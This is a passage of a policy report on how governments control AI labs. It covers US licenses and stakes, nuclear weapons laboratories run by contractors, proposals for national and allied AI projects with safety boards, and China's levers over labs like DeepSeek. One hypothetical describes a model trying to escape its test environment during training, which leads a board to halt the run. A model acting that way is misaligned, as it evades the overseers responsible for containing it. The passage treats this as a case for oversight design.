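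A license requirement gives a government more power than shares without vetoes when the company must keep coming back for permission. The Commerce Department can change its conditions for Nvidia's next batch of chips, but Intel doesn't need approval from the US government, its largest shareholder, to choose a customer or redesign a product. Refusing a license, however, cannot make Nvidia build a data center or keep a factory open. The government's golden share in US Steel gives it something closer to that power, as the Granite City case showed.

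Trump has nevertheless considered a stake in Nvidia. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that the company received no federal grants comparable to Intel's that he could convert into shares, and Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports Bessent's objection that Nvidia needs no government aid. Trump already had influence at the company, although the government owned no stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 during a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage, though he denies wrongdoing. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*, the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump contacted the company and officials assured it that Huang's return posed no security risk.

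The government cannot reliably track where Nvidia's chips go after a sale. A stake like the one it holds in Intel would not help, because that stake carries no information rights. Enforcing a license takes inspectors, and Observer counts only about two dozen export control officers stationed abroad. The Commerce Department's export-enforcement budget is $122 million, less than Nvidia earned in three hours last quarter.

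## Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories

A government that wants more control than shares or licenses give it can own a laboratory outright and hire a contractor to run it. The United States has run its nuclear weapons laboratories this way since 1943. Several proposals for a national AI project borrow from this government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) model.

### Los Alamos and Sandia

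The University of California agreed to run Los Alamos in 1943 without being told what the laboratory was for. The university's president, Robert Gordon Sproul, once guessed in public that the scientists might be devising "a death ray", according to *History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018), a history published by the university. The university employed the staff, but the government chose the director. In the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943), Leslie Groves, the general running the atomic bomb project, and James Conant, President Roosevelt's science adviser, told J. Robert Oppenheimer that he was the scientific director and what his duties were. After the war, the government picked the next director without consulting the university.

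For the next three decades, the two sides mostly settled their differences by discussion. The government set the priorities and provided the budget. The university received a modest fixed payment for its costs, and the government could not fire the university's employees.

Sandia, near Albuquerque, began as an outpost where Los Alamos assembled bombs. The University of California, which ran it, wanted to give it up because its governing board thought a university should not make military hardware in peacetime. In May 1949, President Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to take over, calling it "an opportunity to render an exceptional service in the national interest" (Truman 1949). Four months earlier, the Justice Department had sued to break up AT&T, objecting to the same combination of research and manufacturing that qualified the company to run Sandia.

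*Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988), a history written for Sandia, describes the negotiations. AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, insisted on taking no profit and no fee, partly because he feared the company would be accused of profiting from weapons. General James McCormack of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to pay a fee so that the commission could criticize the work and "make AT&T pay for blunders". Frederick Lack, who negotiated for AT&T's manufacturing arm, replied that a company working for nothing should be free to run the laboratory by "good industrial practice". AT&T got its way, and the government lost one of its means of controlling the company.

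A new subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, ran the laboratory but owned almost nothing. AT&T's manufacturing arm invested $1,000 in it, which Sandia put into a savings bond. In 1979, a US marshal was told that a box holding the bond contained all of the corporation's assets. The government owned the buildings, furniture and records, and decided whether to patent the staff's inventions. It also reimbursed every cost except those resulting from bad faith or willful misconduct by senior company officers.

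On the day AT&T took over, Sandia had 1,742 employees, and only 14 of them came from AT&T's companies. Nearly all the others had worked for the university the day before. Unlike Hart and Moore's dissatisfied customer, the government had dropped the firm but kept both the equipment and the people who knew how to use it. AT&T later decided to leave, and its last contract ended in September 1993 (Los Angeles Times' *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab*). Most of the staff stayed again when another company took over.

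### The contract today

The Energy Department now runs 16 of its 17 national laboratories through management and operating contracts. The department decides what each laboratory is for, owns the site and equipment, and has broad rights to the results. The contractor hires and manages the staff and chooses the methods. Several provisions help the department enforce its decisions.

| Provision | What the department can do |
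|---|---|
| Yearly evaluation | Grade the contractor on science, safety, security and management |
| Fee | Pay more or less depending on the grade |
| Directives | Add new rules to the contract on its own authority |
| Key personnel | Approve or reject the contractor's choice of laboratory director |
| Re-competition | Let the contract expire and invite other bidders |

The power to issue directives is the most important of these for residual control. If the contract doesn't cover whether employees may use a commercial chatbot, for example, the department can add a rule to the list that the contractor must follow. It has to let the contractor explain what the rule would cost, but it doesn't need the contractor's agreement. In the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, by contrast, neither side could change the terms alone.

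People who work with these laboratories often say that the government decides "the what" and the contractor decides "the how". Livermore, Rocky Flats and Los Alamos each show a different weakness in this division of labor.

### Livermore: scientists who chose the mission

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and North Korea invaded the South less than a year later. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's official history (2022), the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller then argued for a second weapons laboratory to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission did not want one. Teller took his case to the Pentagon and to the congressional committee that oversaw the commission, and by the spring of 1952 he had so much support that the commission gave in. Livermore opened on September 2 as a branch of Lawrence's own laboratory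 at the University of California.

Officially the government had decided what to build, but the weapons scientist Edward Teller and a professor at the government's main contractor had done as much as any official to bring about that decision, and the contractor gained a second laboratory from it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Teller had real authority. He got it by going around the agency in charge to other officials who could overrule it, which is easier when a project answers to several authorities. This was not improper, because Congress and the military are entitled to expert advice and were free to ignore Teller's.

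Having two laboratories also let the government check one's claims against the other's. If one said a lighter warhead was impossible, the government could ask the other instead of taking its word. Livermore's first two test explosions, in 1953, failed, but within a few years it had designed the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. A government with two AI laboratories could compare their claims in the same way, though it would have to divide its chips between them or buy twice as many.

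### Rocky Flats: methods that nobody wanted to examine

Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons. Rockwell International ran it for the Energy Department from 1975. On June 6, 1989, FBI and Environmental Protection Agency agents raided the plant. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes, including storing hazardous waste without a permit and polluting nearby water, and paid a fine of $18.5 million. The fine was a record for hazardous-waste crimes but was less than the bonuses the department had paid Rockwell for running the plant. Prosecutors charged no individuals, although some grand jurors later said they had wanted to indict some.

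Waste disposal is clearly part of "the how". Hart and colleagues would predict that a contractor skimps on it, but they assume an official who wants it done well. The department wanted plutonium cores, and careful disposal would have slowed production. Rockwell argued in its defense that the department had known about its practices and had left it no lawful place to put some of the waste. The department had also maintained for years that the federal hazardous-waste law did not apply to its weapons plants, until a court rejected that argument in 1984.

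A government AI project could have the same problem. If officials want a model before a rival country has one, and the contractor earns its fee by delivering on time, neither has much reason to look hard for evidence that the model is unsafe. A yearly evaluation by the same officials would not help much. At Rocky Flats, it took agencies that had no use for the plant's plutonium cores to investigate it.

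### Los Alamos: security and the threat of competition

By 1998 John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, had known for a year that the FBI suspected a spy in the division that designs nuclear weapons. The FBI forbade him to move the suspect, the scientist Wen Ho Lee, or to tell the president of the University of California, which ran the laboratory. Its contract made the university responsible for following the government's security rules, yet only one of its people was allowed to know about what might be its worst breach. Lee spent 278 days in jail and then pleaded guilty to one count of downloading classified information. The government never proved that he was a spy, and the judge said that its conduct had embarrassed the nation.

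Energy Secretary Bill Richardson wanted several employees dismissed. According to Pelfrey, Richardson invited Browne to breakfast, arrived with television crews and demanded the firings on camera. Browne refused. The university later disciplined three people, but more mildly than Richardson had wanted. The contractor therefore kept its right to hire and fire despite pressure from a cabinet secretary at the height of a spy scandal.

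The university had a harder time keeping the contract itself. In 2000 two hard drives with nuclear weapons data disappeared and turned up behind a copy machine. In 2002 reports of purchasing fraud led to a year of audits covering 170,000 transactions. The auditors found $3,000 of fraud and $320,000 of questionable costs in a purchasing budget of $120 million. An Energy Department review praised the university's response and said the department shared the blame. But an open competition became unavoidable in April 2003, when one of the university's strongest supporters in the Senate endorsed it.

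The University of California kept its contract to run Los Alamos "despite repeated security and safety lapses", according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos*. It bid with the engineering company Bechtel and beat a team of Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas. Fox News' *U. of California Re-Awarded Los Alamos Labs Contract* reported that the new contract was worth up to $512 million over seven years and could run for as long as 20. The Energy Department had raised the fee to attract private companies and required a partner to handle the business side.

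The competition therefore changed the terms of the contract more than it changed who ran the laboratory. When the government replaced that team in 2018, the University of California was a member of the new one too. The threat of losing a contract is weaker when the government can find the same expertise in few other places, but it still made the university accept conditions it had resisted for years.

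### Too little oversight or too much

Soon after the Rocky Flats raid, the Energy Department began sending large inspection teams to its laboratories. A team of 61 spent five weeks at the university's Berkeley laboratory, found no serious violations and wrote a 700-page report. Ronald Brady, who negotiated for the university and so was hardly neutral, complained that the department wanted to tell a scientist what to do on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. A government task force, which had no contract to defend, concluded in 1995 that the laboratories were contractor-operated in name only and had become "a virtual GOGO", meaning government-owned and government-operated.

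Twenty years later, Congress asked another panel to look at the problem. The Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (2015) reported unanimously that the laboratories had not realized their full potential, and "rebuilding trust" was one of its six themes. The Department of Energy (2016) counted 36 recommendations in the report. Ambrose (2016), in *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs*, noted that the department largely agreed, and that the report was the latest in a long series to find the department's relationship with the laboratories dysfunctional.

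The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected in *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* to the idea that excessive oversight was the main problem. It accepted that red tape might be hurting some laboratories but thought that others still needed close supervision, given their recent history.

The commission's chairmen told Congress that relations were usually less broken at the laboratories under the department's Office of Science, which mostly do unclassified research (E&E News). That fits both accounts, since close supervision may have soured relations at the weapons laboratories, or failures there may have led to the supervision. Either way, a secret AI project would probably have more in common with Los Alamos than with a particle physics laboratory.

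### AI labs inside the national laboratories

So far, AI companies have supplied and partnered with the national laboratories but have not run any of them. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that scientists from Livermore and Sandia also use. Los Alamos later moved the machine to a classified network. Because a copy of the weights is on the government's machine, the laboratory can keep using the model even if its relationship with OpenAI breaks down.

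In February 2025 about a thousand scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying OpenAI and Anthropic models on their own research problems. That summer Livermore made Claude available to around 10,000 employees. The Genesis Mission has since brought in more companies.

The laboratories also have knowledge that AI companies may lack. Since 2024, government nuclear weapons specialists have tested whether Claude reveals dangerous nuclear information. They later helped Anthropic build a classifier to detect conversations involving such information, which was 96 percent accurate in early tests. Anthropic could not have judged alone which answers were dangerous, because much of the relevant information is classified. The government helped without owning Claude or deciding what Anthropic trained next.

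### An AI laboratory on the same model

Suppose the government went further and built a GOCO laboratory to train frontier models. It would own the data center and the weights, and a contractor would employ the researchers. If the contract followed the weapons laboratories, the six decision rights would divide roughly like this:

| Decision | Government | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Approves large runs and can stop any run | Proposes and carries out the runs |
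| Weights | Owns them and the machines they are on | Works with them on site |
| Release | Decides whether a model leaves the site | Tests the model and advises |
| Permitted uses | Sets them | Can object but not refuse |
| People | Grants clearances and approves the director | Hires, pays and assigns everyone else |
| Computing power | Divides it between programs | Schedules it day to day |

The government would have far more formal authority than it has over any AI lab today. But the rule that the government decides what to build and the contractor decides how would be harder to apply to AI than it was to bombs. An official can specify a warhead's weight and explosive power and leave the design to physicists. For a language model, the methods largely determine what the product is. Officials could write that the model must refuse unlawful orders, but the researchers would choose the thousands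 of training examples that show it what an unlawful order looks like. Officials could either leave those choices to the contractor, which would then settle much of the model's behavior, or review every example, which is what Brady complained about.

The contractor would also want protection from lawsuits. AT&T demanded it at Sandia, and the government agreed to cover damage to outsiders even when the company had been negligent. An AI contractor could reasonably ask for the same, since a stolen or malfunctioning model might do more damage than any company could pay for. But a company that bears none of the cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one, so the government would have to supervise it more closely.

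### A centralized project and its brakes

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes safeguards for a single government project that would contain all frontier AI development, but takes no position on whether the government should create one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.) The main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would pass a law letting the board forbid the project from training a large model at a new level of computing power, or from using a new model internally for research. The board would judge whether a step was technically safe and leave strategy to others, though she concedes that safety and strategy overlap, since fear of a rival may change how much risk the board's members accept.

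The board would vote before training starts, after the main phase of training, before anyone in the project uses the model, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. Each time, the researchers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The project would go ahead only if a supermajority agreed.

Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips, and on day 40 a junior engineer finds that the model has been trying to get out of its test environment. She tells a designated colleague, who stops the run. Within an hour, she has to justify the halt in a report to the project's compliance and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, they refer it to the board and a senior official a few hours later. At $2 per chip-hour, each day of waiting costs $4.8 million. If the board has seven members and needs a two-thirds majority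 to resume, three members can keep the run stopped by voting against resuming.

The president could also order a halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that letting so many people stop the project invites sabotage, but she would require senior approval for anything longer than a brief pause. Restarting would be much harder than stopping, which makes sense if a mistake could be irreversible.

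The proposal deals with the problem at Rocky Flats better than a yearly evaluation would, because the people who judge the risk would be separate from the people who must deliver the model. But the contractor's researchers would write the safety cases, so the board would depend on them for most of what it knew. Hastings-Woodhouse would add an internal audit team and a separate team to estimate the risks, but she notes that experts in both AI and auditing are rare.

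The board might also be less independent than it looks. Its members would be appointed much like those of bodies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed one of that commission's members before his term ended. A president in a hurry to finish a model might also dismiss a board member who kept voting no.

She argues that a single project could set one standard for pausing without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. A less careful foreign project could still overtake it. She also doubts that anyone will know how to write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model before someone can train one, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to stop at some point. The hardest question for her design is whether a government that had launched the project to win a race would accept stopping.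 Her partial answer is a separate effort, perhaps at Sandia, to develop ways to check that other countries have stopped too.

### An allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States share such a project with allies and companies. The partners would jointly buy the newest chips, build a cluster in the United States under American security, and train a frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would build a larger cluster for the next model, and chipmakers would sell their best chips first to the partnership, and perhaps eventually only to it. Private companies could join or make do with smaller models.

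Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners. He thinks a voting system is unlikely because it could lead to deadlock or leave the US outvoted. The partners' influence would come mainly from their ability to leave. Some could withhold essential supplies, since the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. A company would have less influence because, once the partnership was the only buyer of the best chips, a company that left could no longer train a frontier model.

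He also suggests that the project could send a finished model's weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, much as an enrichment plant ships uranium to power stations. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or trained dangerous abilities into them. This would give allies more than a promise of access. But weights are harder to account for than uranium, because a power station's stock shrinks if it secretly passes on fuel, while copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

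Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project best on five, including safety and legitimacy, but behind a national project on security and last on feasibility. He says these are his own judgments. The case for sharing costs has weakened since he wrote. He thought frontier clusters might soon cost more than companies could afford, but judging by their capital spending in 2025, the largest technology companies can still pay for them. His argument that an allied project would alarm other countries less doesn't depend on cost. A surprise move against a rival is harder to plan when several governments have to know about it.

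### A laboratory that only tests

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a much more modest laboratory, sponsored by the Commerce Department, to study and evaluate models that companies have already trained. It would help develop international standards, look for security flaws and advise on export controls. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a full version, the proposal points to a software institute with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

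The proposed laboratory would be a federally funded research and development center, as most of the Energy Department's laboratories are. Such a center has a long-term relationship with its government sponsor but can hire outside civil-service rules. It must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use its inside information to compete with private companies. Setting one up would take about 18 months by the proposal's estimate, which is a long time in AI. Since the laboratory would own no frontier models, it would leave all six decision rights with the AI companies but help the government judge what they say about their models.

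### Who would run it

AT&T could run Sandia without much conflict of interest because it didn't sell nuclear weapons. But the companies best able to run a frontier AI laboratory all sell frontier AI. If OpenAI were the contractor and its staff found a way to halve the cost of training, they would still know how to do it when they went back to work on ChatGPT.

The fee would do little to keep the contractor focused on the government's model. The 2005 Los Alamos contract paid a fee of up to about $73 million a year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI took in that much in a day and a third. If a contractor earned an extra $500 million by moving its 50 best researchers from the government project to a commercial one, it would come out ahead even if the government withheld the whole fee.

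Defenders of the model can point to Sandia as a precedent. The government could require the contractor to run an AI laboratory through a separate corporation with its own staff and no assets, and bar the parent company from selling to that corporation. AT&T received only nonexclusive rights to Sandia's inventions, and the government could license an AI laboratory's discoveries to every American lab on the same terms. That would remove the contractor's advantage, but it would also spread any dangerous technique more widely. The government could instead choose a university or a nonprofit as the contractor, which would have no product to protect but much less experience training frontier models.

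### Money, pay and customers

A government AI laboratory would also have richer private competitors. Los Alamos, with a budget of roughly $5 billion a year, has none, because only the government pays for nuclear weapons. The usual reply is that the government could bring in the companies' money instead of outspending them, and Belfield thinks companies would invest in a partnership that let them profit from the results. But investors who expect a profit will also expect a say in when a model goes on sale, and every concession to them would leave the government with less of the control it built the laboratory to get.

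Pay is a problem for any public project. The Federation says that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and that senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. A contractor can pay above the civil-service scale, which is one of the main attractions of the GOCO model. But federal law limits how much of an employee's pay the government will reimburse, to roughly $670,000 in 2025, with possible exceptions for scarce scientists, and a government laboratory can't offer stock.

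The Federation of American Scientists replies that researchers care about more than salary, since they have been leaving industry for much lower-paid university jobs where they can choose their own problems and publish what they find. This is a good argument for a laboratory that does open research on evaluation, but a poor one for a secret training project, which would offer neither the salary nor the freedom to publish. Such a project would have to attract researchers by appealing to their patriotism and by having the largest computer.

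Unlike a warhead, a frontier model also has customers outside the military. Hospitals, banks and students can use the same weights that help a military plan a cyberattack. If the weights could never leave an isolated government site, the public would lose most of the benefit. Defenders can cite nuclear power. In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly and let private companies build reactors, while weapons stayed in the national laboratories. An AI project could likewise keep its newest model on the government site and license older or weaker ones to companies. The licensed models would have to be good enough to compete with what foreign labs were selling.

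### Would the experts stay?

The government could change Sandia's operator because the staff stayed. They had few other places to work, since the law at the time barred private companies from making the material for bombs. An AI researcher who disliked a new contractor could have an offer from another lab within days, and might take much of a project's practical knowledge with her. If enough of her colleagues did the same, the government would have as much trouble training a successor model as it would after a Defense Production Act order. It could prevent this only by leaving researchers few other places to work, for example by buying up the best chips, which would mean controlling the whole industry rather than one laboratory.

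A GOCO laboratory would still help the government learn how frontier AI is developed. A former researcher at an AI lab told Harris and Harris that officials don't really know what goes on in the labs, and that labs try to crack down on technical staff they suspect of talking to the government. At a GOCO laboratory, officials could work on site and read the results of a training run as they came in. How much they understood would depend on whom the government had hired. The evaluation laboratory that the Federation proposes could train people to understand these results, and they would be useful even if the government never built a frontier model.

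## China's military-civil fusion

Chinese officials have begun to limit where AI researchers can go. Some AI staff at DeepSeek and at the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba now need permission to travel abroad, although the state runs neither company. In the United States, by contrast, a government AI laboratory could lose its researchers to any company that made them a better offer.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology, companies and research serve military needs, and making military resources serve civilian ones. The policy mainly concerns who supplies the military, though foreign governments often use the term when discussing the state's power over AI companies. Most of that power comes from other laws and from the Communist Party, and would exist without the policy.

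### How it became a national strategy

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion in 2007. Under Xi Jinping, civilian technology was also supposed to strengthen the army, and competition from private firms was supposed to spur the state-owned arms makers to improve. Xi made the policy a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017 the Party leadership created a central commission to run it, which Xi chairs, according to Observer. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, though the goals seem unchanged.

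The policy works through five main channels:

- **Procurement.** The army publishes many of its tenders, and private companies can bid for them.
- **Joint laboratories.** In 2018 the search company Baidu and an institute of China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned defense company, set up a laboratory for military command technology.
- **State funds.** A national military-civil fusion fund started in 2018 with 56 billion yuan, and provinces invest as well.
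- **Standards.** A 2017 revision of the standardization law tells officials to use civilian standards in the military where they fit, and military standards in industry.
- **Talent.** State programs recruit researchers from abroad and encourage them to move between companies and institutes.

The Chinese army's own purchasing notices are the best public evidence of what it gets from military-civil fusion. This is much harder to find out than what officials want, which policy documents and signing ceremonies show.

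### What the army buys, and from whom

McFaul and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the army published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a subset by hand. The "AI-related" category is broad and includes drones, translation software, virtual-reality training and logistics systems. 3,789 organizations bid, and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers then looked up who owned the 338 that had won at least two.

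| | State-owned companies | Nontraditional vendors | Universities and institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 40 | 243 | 55 |
| Contracts won | roughly 410 | 764 | 423 |
| Recorded value | $242.9 million | $100.8 million | $43.4 million |
| Average contract | $747,340 | $170,048 | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors, which are companies that report no state ownership, won nearly half of the contracts in this group but only about a quarter of the money. Two-thirds of these vendors started after 2010. CETC won 90 contracts, while iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition company, was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20.

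A few newer companies have gone beyond small software jobs. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016 by a former designer of state-built fighter jets, sold the army's Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown near Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the Chinese army with a complete weapons system.

The study covers no classified purchases and is missing a set of notices from early 2023. More than a quarter of the notices give no price. Some of the vendors counted as nontraditional almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state. Each notice names only the three best bids, so losing bidders are undercounted. That makes the three groups' similar win rates, each just over 60 percent, weaker evidence of real competition. China's private technology sector was growing fast anyway, and McFaul and colleagues say they cannot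 tell whether military-civil fusion caused the newer firms' success.

The sums are small. The 243 nontraditional vendors together won about half the ceiling of a single Pentagon agreement with Anthropic, though a ceiling is not spending and the Chinese total omits secret contracts. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a later study of the army's requests for bids, found mostly small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Nobody could train a frontier model on those terms. The army seems to be buying applications, so the data are weak evidence of who would control the underlying models.

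Evidence of Chinese frontier labs' military ties is thin and disputed. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay, finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, and contrasts this with Anthropic's and OpenAI's work for the Pentagon. But in June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against US targets. Alibaba denied the accusation. The US government has not published enough for outsiders to check either claim.

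The Chinese army may hardly need DeepSeek's cooperation to use models the company has already released, because DeepSeek publishes their weights. The army can download them and pay another company to install them. But the state would need power over DeepSeek to control its next model.

### Party committees

China's company law requires companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for Communist Party activities, and the Party's charter calls for a branch wherever at least three members work. Alibaba has had a Party committee for many years. Little is publicly known about the Party's organization inside DeepSeek.

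Under the Chinese Communist Party's charter, the Party committee in a state-owned company discusses and decides major business questions. In a private company, the committee is supposed to "guide and supervise" the company in obeying the law, and it has no formal vote on products or research. It can still tell officials what is happening inside the company and tell managers what officials want.

A case at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, suggests that a company's Party committee would have much less influence without regulators behind it. In April 2018 regulators shut down ByteDance's popular joke app for vulgar content. The founder, Zhang Yiming, responded with a public apology and promised to strengthen Party work and expand his team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

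### Golden shares and state investors

In China, golden shares are officially called "special management shares", and 2017 rules on internet news provide for them in qualifying companies. The social-media company Weibo, which has to report to American investors, has disclosed unusually clear terms. A state-backed fund bought 1 percent of one of Weibo's subsidiaries in 2020. The fund can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and that director can veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising.

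State-backed investors took a similar stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021. In January 2023, a fund linked to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, took 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary connected with its video and browser businesses. Alibaba develops its AI models elsewhere in the group and, as with US Steel, a share in one subsidiary doesn't automatically give its holder powers over the rest. The known examples were designed to control news and entertainment, and none is known to include a veto over training a model.

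China's national AI fund invested about $150 million directly in DeepSeek in June 2026, when the company raised more than $7.4 billion from investors for the first time. The fund's stake is around 0.3 percent at a valuation of $50 billion. Most outside investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* relays a Reuters report that the fund is the only outside investor with voting rights and is exempt from a five-year ban on selling, though Reuters could not fully verify this.

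These terms show both Liang's bargaining power and its limits. The fund had planned to lead the round but ended up with a very small share of it. Yet it got voting rights, which Tencent, one of China's richest companies, apparently did not. Liang can easily outvote the fund, and nobody has reported that it has a veto. A board seat or a right to information would matter more than its 0.3 percent of the votes.

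The state's position in DeepSeek has since grown. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part in a second funding round in October 2026.

### The intelligence law

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organization and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for such help. Anyone who obstructs their work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime.

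An agency could plausibly use this law to get DeepSeek's user records, or a copy of an unreleased model that its officers needed. It is less clear that "support" includes training a new model for them. Defenders of Chinese companies point out that the law also requires officers to act legally and respect people's rights. In 2018, lawyers for the telecom company Huawei argued that the law gave the state no power to make Huawei plant spying tools in its equipment.

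Critics reply that these limits offer little protection if nobody can enforce them. A company that thought an intelligence request was illegal would have to object to the agency itself or go to a court that answers to the same Party. The critics have the stronger argument, but it doesn't establish how often agencies make such requests. The absence of public cases is almost no evidence either way, because the requests must be kept secret.

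### Data and algorithm rules

The government openly regulates AI services. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can ask the company where its training data came from and how the algorithm works. The chatbot's output must also reflect "core socialist values".

The measures exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. DeepSeek could therefore train a powerful model and use it internally, or supply it to the army, without registering it under these rules. The measures give the state strong control over public release but much less over training.

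Rules on software flaws could matter more for a model like Mythos. In November 2021 an Alibaba engineer discovered a serious flaw in Log4j, software that companies use worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended Alibaba's cloud unit from a cybersecurity partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. The punishment was mild, but it showed that officials expected to hear about flaws early. A Chinese lab whose model discovered thousands of flaws would come under much more pressure to report them.

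In a more recent case, the Cyberspace Administration was investigating the AI labs DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which cites Gizmodo. The agency suspected them of passing users' requests to Claude. If so, Chinese users' data had gone abroad without the users' knowledge. Such an investigation lets officials examine a lab's systems for a non-military reason.

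### Permission to leave the country

State companies in China have long kept the passports of senior executives. By May 2026, officials had also told some founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms that they needed approval to travel abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Straits Times. Previously, some engineers had only had to report their travel plans. Officials choose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank. In September, the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain executives, according to InternetUA, which also cites Bloomberg.

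State Council Order No. 841, which took effect on September 15, gives part of this a clearer legal basis. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* quotes Article 4, which lets officials stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules and may endanger "industrial security or technological security" as a result. The regulation sets no maximum length for these bans. Officials normally have to give written notice with their legal reasons, but Chiang Rai Times' *China Unveils Sweeping Border Rules That Spark Global Debate* reports an exception for national security, which officials would most likely use against an AI researcher.

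On paper, then, a person must break a rule before officials can stop them from leaving. Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841*, a legal commentary, concludes that officials may not stop someone from leaving just because of their job or employer. In the practice Bloomberg describes, officials go further and choose people for what they know. They could rely on the older exit law, which lets them stop anyone whose departure may endanger national security and interests.

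Officials deny that they are closing the border. Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026) gives the immigration agency's position in its title. Cheng Xiezhong, a law professor in Beijing, said the rules were urgently needed to protect national security, according to World Journal's *中國公布出境入境規定 危害國安、違反出口管制禁出境*. The rules could matter a great deal to the few hundred people who know how to train a frontier model, though most travelers probably won't notice them.

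A travel ban keeps a researcher in China, but it can't make her work hard or stop her from moving to another Chinese lab. It may also encourage ambitious students to leave before they are important enough to need permission. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh said that returning to China might now be a "one way" journey.

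### State-backed computing

Chinese labs are short of advanced chips, partly because of US export controls, so whoever can supply computing power has influence over them. The Cairo Review reports that the government agency supervising the largest state-owned companies is pushing them to build more computing capacity. China's new five-year plan mentions state purchases of computing services and a national system to monitor and dispatch computing power. Such a system could eventually let officials decide which lab's work runs first.

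DeepSeek is more exposed to this than Alibaba, which owns one of China's biggest cloud businesses. According to Mint, DeepSeek is probably hoping to use its new money to secure more domestic computing power. Its earlier experience suggests that officials can influence a company's choice of chips but can't make those chips work sooner. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The training runs kept failing, so the company went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept trying to use Huawei's for running the model. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* notes that V4, released in April 2026, could run on Huawei chips.

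The state can also keep labs from buying foreign chips. Information Age reports that Trump said in 2026 that Beijing had mostly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own". Trump had an interest in blaming Beijing for weak sales, but his explanation fits China's policy of self-reliance. If he was right, officials were accepting slower progress at Chinese labs in the hope of a secure domestic supply of chips.

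### Foreign deals

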